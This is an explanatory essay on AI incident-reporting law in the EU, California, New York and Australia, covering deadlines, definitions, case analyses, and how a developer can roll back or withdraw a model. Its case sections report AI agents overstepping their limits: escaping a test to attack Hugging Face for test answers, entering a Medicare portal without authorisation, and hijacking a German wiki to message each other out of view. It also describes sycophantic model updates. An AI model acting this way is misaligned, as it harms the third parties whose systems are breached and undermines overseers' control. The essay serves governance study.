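Regulators can rarely observe what happens inside an AI company, so they usually learn of a failure from the company or the news. A few laws now require companies to report failures, but most apply to only a handful of developers, and nearly all apply only after someone has suffered serious harm.

### Who must report, to whom and how fast

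The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. The act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, specifies the deadline in days.

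In the United States, California's SB 53 covers frontier developers, the few companies that train the largest models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. It uses California's definition of an incident but sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, as passed in 2025, requires yearly figures rather than reports of individual cases.

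| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authority or the EU's AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
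| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | New York State | 72 hours |
| California SB 243 (reports from July 2027) | Operators of companion chatbots | How often they referred users to crisis services, and their procedures | Office of Suicide Prevention | Once a year |

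In the EU, a serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" allows a death to count even if a chatbot was only one of several causes.

California's definition is much narrower. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of critical safety incident:

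- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

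Only the last of the four kinds can occur without injury or damage. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same four kinds, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

Older and broader laws also cover some AI failures. The EU's data protection law requires companies to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers must also report severe security incidents and any weakness in their digital products that attackers are exploiting, as the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page explains. Neither duty would apply to a chatbot that encourages delusions. There are few other reporting duties outside Europe and the United States, although *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists China alongside the EU as having a mandate by July 2025.

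Beyond reporting, Article 72 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use, and the code of practice includes a similar commitment for developers of the largest models. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither text specifies how to analyse the data. They also note that Article 73 and Article 55 reports go to different parts of the EU's system, which has no duty to combine or publish them. As a result, the evidence of a new harm could be split between two authorities.

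### What the EU changed in July 2026

Developers of high-risk systems expected Article 73 to take effect in August 2026, the date given in the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation. A week before the deadline, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act to postpone its main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

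Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendments did not postpone them. But both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the amendments did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. On the most natural reading, the two articles have almost no practical force until December 2027, although a court might disagree.

Even then, many systems will be exempt. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its developer substantially modifies it after the deadline. A company could release a hiring tool in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and run it for years without a duty to monitor it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified.

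The monitoring plan is also still required, but companies have little guidance so far. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template, three months before the first plans are due. Its guidance on incident reports still appears to be a draft. The Commission published it in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. Under the draft, an infringement of fundamental rights counts as a serious incident only if it is significant and large in scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). A biased tool's rejection of a single applicant would therefore not count.

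One change has strengthened the act by giving the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. The AI Office can inspect a company's offices, bring in outside auditors and order the company to keep its records. Keeping records is especially useful for investigating new harms, because investigators may not know which conversations matter until long after the company would normally have deleted them.

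The July amendments did not change Article 55, so for now it contains the EU's main duty in force to report AI incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Four events under these laws

Suppose each event below happened in December 2026 and involved one of the largest developers. Once New York's law takes effect, it would lead to the same results as California's.

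| Event | EU | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| An update like GPT-4o's in April 2025 | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |
| A suicide after long chatbot use | Reportable if the chatbot probably contributed | Almost certainly not reportable |
| An agent's breach of a data portal | Unclear | Probably not reportable |
| A near miss | Not reportable | Reportable only in rare cases of deception |

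When OpenAI reversed the sycophantic update, it knew of complaints but not of any serious injury. A chatbot's flattery counts as a serious incident only if it contributes to serious harm. If a family had told OpenAI that week about a relative in a psychiatric hospital, the company might have had to report that single case, because serious harm to health can include mental illness. It would not have had to report the puzzling emails that Sam Altman received in March 2025, although they were the earlier and more useful warning.

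A suicide is the clearest case for a report in the EU, but the developer may not learn of the death until the family sues. A small company that runs a companion app on its own modest model has no duty under Article 55, and its app will usually fall outside the high-risk categories even after 2027. California's SB 53 would not require a report either, because few lawyers would describe a chatbot encouraging suicide as a developer losing control of a frontier model. Under SB 243, the operator's yearly total would include the times the chatbot referred the user to a crisis line, but not the death.

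The data portal is the hardest case. Arnold and Llerena apply California's definition of a reportable incident to a similar event in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, so only the clause on deception could apply, and it has three conditions. The first is that the system deceived its developer. The agents broke through restrictions to get the answers to a test, which might count as deception or might only mean that they used every available means. The second condition is arguably met, because the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The third, a materially greater risk of catastrophe, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, but they object that officials would often need a report to find out whether these conditions hold.

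In the EU, the duty to report an incident may depend on whether the model had been released. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies to a model that escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents of this kind may not be.

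A near miss, such as a nurse catching a wrong dose in an AI-written summary, falls outside both the EU's and California's definitions. Both require actual harm, except for California's clause on deception. A hospital could see fifty such errors in a month without anyone having to report them to an authority.

### Old incidents and new duties

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined how often accounts of real incidents contain any sign of the monitoring and reporting that recent rules call for. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and excluded older cases, scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes, leaving 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They then used software to search the accounts for keywords on topics such as monitoring, notification and recall.

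In 77.1% of the incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. Where Article 73 would have applied, it found no evidence of a report in 82.9%. Some form of recall, suspension or removal was much more common, at 57.5%, but it usually came after the harm and in response to outside pressure.

These figures do not measure how often companies broke the law, because all of the incidents happened before Articles 72 and 73 took effect, and a news article may not mention a confidential report even if the company filed one. A keyword search can also match irrelevant articles, such as one that says a school suspended a pupil rather than a system.

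Companies' own monitoring had detected only 24 of the incidents. Of these, 87.5% counted as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders had found. This gap is the study's most striking result but also its least reliable, because the scoring for Article 72 took into account how an incident was detected. An incident that a company found itself was therefore likely to score well almost by definition. Mumtaz and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may find and fix many problems that never become public. The study does support the more modest conclusion that when an AI failure reaches the news, the public usually can't tell whether anyone was monitoring the system.

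### Three months to warn Australia

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved some non-public data, although OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in parliament.

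| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
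| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | 92 |

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. A legal deadline would have reduced only part of the delay, because such deadlines generally start when a company becomes aware of an incident. Counting from 12 August, a 15-day limit would have brought the email forward by 14 days and a 72-hour limit by 26. If OpenAI knew earlier, the gain would have been larger. But most of the 92 days passed before OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened that period.

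The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI had described a "security vulnerability" in an email to an address that takes tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. A weekend followed, and staff then had to verify the claim before passing it to their superiors. A country that requires companies to report will also need an address that somebody monitors at night, and a form that separates reports like "our agent entered your system" from ordinary tips.

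In November the government released 18 recommendations from a review of the affair and accepted them all. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), treats the breach as an early real-world example of the challenges of governing advanced AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour. That wording is more cautious than The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), which describes the outcome as a mandate. If the AI safety legislation planned for 2027 requires reports of misaligned behaviour, Australia would cover some events that have done no damage, which the EU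 and California mostly do not.

In a European case, outside researchers noticed the problem before the company did. OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki, written about 18,000 posts in two months and used it to pass messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the Commission has confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI but will not say when it arrived. Nobody has shown that the agents did measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any.

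### From a warning to a decision

A report or an alarm starts a series of decisions, and staff have to make the early ones on poor evidence. In triage, they discard obvious false alarms and rank the rest by how severe the harm could be and how quickly it could spread. Certainty should count for less at this stage, so a plausible report of one death deserves attention before a well-documented rise in rude replies.

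The team should then preserve the evidence before anyone changes the system. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish technical context, such as the conversation, the agent's actions and its permissions, from organisational context, such as who approved a recent change and what safeguards they relied on. A rushed fix can destroy both. For instance, if the developer deletes the faulty version, nobody can later test whether it was the cause. The developer should therefore keep a copy that only investigators can run.

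Cause is in some ways easier to judge with a model than with a drug. Investigators can run the same conversation several hundred times on both the suspect version and its predecessor. If the new version endorses a delusion in 40% of replies and the old one in 10%, the update almost certainly made that kind of reply more common. To judge whether such replies made anybody ill, investigators also need to know whether cases began after the update, whether heavier users were more affected, and whether new cases became rarer once the version was withdrawn.

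These answers can take weeks, and people may be getting hurt in the meantime. A rough calculation helps in deciding whether to wait:

expected cases avoided by acting now = chance that the version is the cause × extra cases per week × weeks of investigation

If there is a 30% chance that a version is causing 20 extra serious cases a week, and an investigation would take three weeks, acting at once would prevent 18 cases on average, even though the version is probably not the cause. The developer has to weigh this against what users would lose from the fix. The CDC reasoned in much the same way when it suspended RotaShield.

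A developer with a hosted model has several provisional measures to choose from:

| Measure | How soon it can work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Change the standing instructions or add a filter | Hours | May hide the fault without removing it |
| Roll back to the previous version | About a day | The previous version may share the fault or lack a security fix |
| Restrict a feature or a group of users | Hours to days | The developer must know what or whom to restrict |
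| Withdraw the model | Hours to days | Everyone loses it, including people who depend on it |

OpenAI used the first two, in that order, after the GPT-4o update. The order makes sense whenever the quick measure is easy to reverse. Restriction is the most precise measure if the harm has a known pattern. A developer could end conversations after a certain length, switch off memory between chats, cut an agent's access to the internet or, if it knows users' ages, keep a version from those under 18.

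A rollback can also cause damage. Businesses build software around a particular version, and a hospital's note-writing assistant may start making different mistakes after a change. Agents may be interrupted halfway through a task. Deployers therefore need notice, even if only an hour's. The developer also has to check afterwards that the rate of harm has fallen. If it hasn't, the update was probably not the cause, or not the only one, and the team has to restart the investigation from the evidence it kept.

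### Recalling a product and withdrawing a model

In EU law, a withdrawal stops a product from reaching new customers, while a recall gets back the copies that customers already have or puts them out of use. A car recall is slow and rarely complete, because each owner has to read a letter and drive to a garage.

For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall are almost the same because the model runs on the developer's computers. Switching it off stops every new conversation at once, whether or not users have heard about the problem.

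A company can replace a hosted model quickly, but it can also do so without telling anybody, whereas the owner of a recalled product learns from the recall letter that it was dangerous. Someone who stopped taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice may not learn that the version was faulty, and may keep following the advice after the version is withdrawn. Code, contracts and medical notes written by a faulty model also stay in use. A complete response would therefore include a message to the users most likely to be affected, with the dates, the kind of error and what to check. For an agent, the developer would also have to cancel its passwords and look for changes it made to other people's systems.

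Once people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot in practice recall it. The file runs on their own machines without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot shut it off remotely. Users may have copied it under another name or retrained it for a new purpose. The developer can take the file down, ask hosting platforms to do the same, publish a warning and offer a corrected version, but the correction protects only people who install it. Authorities could forbid hospitals and schools to use the old version, but a ban would be much harder to enforce against anonymous individuals.

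Early detection is therefore less useful for a downloadable model, unless it happens before people download the weights. A developer that plans to release a model's weights could first offer it as a hosted service for several months. Harms that appeared in that period would still be reversible.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take its two most advanced models offline. They came back online on 1 July. An executive order issued that June had called for voluntary access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Arnold and Llerena see the government's response to Mythos, one of Anthropic's models, as a sign that federal officials will take the lead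 on serious threats to national security.

The episode shows that a government can have a hosted model switched off quickly, but it is a poor precedent for consumer harms. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, so they would be poorly suited to dealing with a chatbot that was making Americans ill. They also don't require officials to publish the evidence for a withdrawal or the conditions for ending it, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether 19 days was too long or too short.

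The EU's new procedure is slower and more open. The AI Office normally has to tell a company its preliminary findings before ruling that the company has broken the act, and it must publish the decision. It must also notify the national authority before ordering a withdrawal or recall. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's Court of Justice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to use all its powers over frontier models, up to removing them from the market.

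### How low to set the threshold

Arnold and Llerena argue for much lower reporting thresholds. If companies have to report only mass casualties and enormous losses, governments will learn little that they would not have learned from the news. Arnold and Llerena would require a report when an event is likely to change what officials or the public believe about the risks, for example because it was unexpected, revealed a dangerous ability or exposed a failed safeguard. The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches would easily qualify, and the first delusional spirals might too.

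The obvious objection to a duty to report is the number of reports it would produce. At OpenAI's 2025 rate, about 700,000 ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, so reporting each of them weekly would produce about 36 million reports a year. No agency could investigate even a small part of them, however well language models sorted them.

The solution is probably to ask for different amounts of detail about different events. Arnold and Llerena suggest broad categories for brief reports and narrow ones for demanding reports. A workable division might be:

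- **Within days:** a short notice of any death or serious injury that the system may have contributed to, any unauthorised access to someone else's computers, and the first known case of an unexpected and potentially harmful behaviour.
- **Every quarter:** counts of common problems by version, with the amount of use, so that officials can calculate rates.
- **On request:** conversations, test results and internal messages about a particular event.

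The first list should stay short because a behaviour counts as new only the first time it is reported. Later cases would go into the quarterly counts unless someone was seriously hurt.

Arnold and Llerena would also make low thresholds less of a burden by letting a company send a simple notice during an emergency, when its engineers are needed elsewhere, and requiring the details once the event is over. They complain that existing state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, which would not reveal how the company detected the Hugging Face breach, how long that took or whether there had been earlier signs. The Commission has had to ask for such details separately. In November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

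Legal exposure is a more serious obstacle to reporting than paperwork. A report can lead to a fine, an order to withdraw the system or a civil claim, even though the Commission says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. One breach may also require separate reports under AI, data protection and cybersecurity law, each with its own deadline. A single form that goes to all the authorities would remove some of that burden. Keeping early notices confidential would also help, as would letting companies pool and anonymise reports of minor events. However, anonymous reports are of little use for tracing a fault to a particular version of the system.

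A reporting duty that depends on what a company knows can also reward companies for not looking. OpenAI had something to report to Australia because it had searched billions of old agent runs. A competitor that never searched would have had nothing to report and would have avoided the bad press. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in laws that tie reporting to risk assessments without saying how thorough the assessments must be. Lower reporting thresholds therefore need a minimum duty to search, which Article 72 could supply for high-risk systems from December 2027. They also need heavier penalties for failing to search than for promptly reporting what a search found.

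Reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal models, so a warning could stay with a state agency that has no power to address the danger. The AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries that have signed agreements to protect it. Without such an agreement, EU regulators could learn of a fault in an American chatbot weeks before the US government did.
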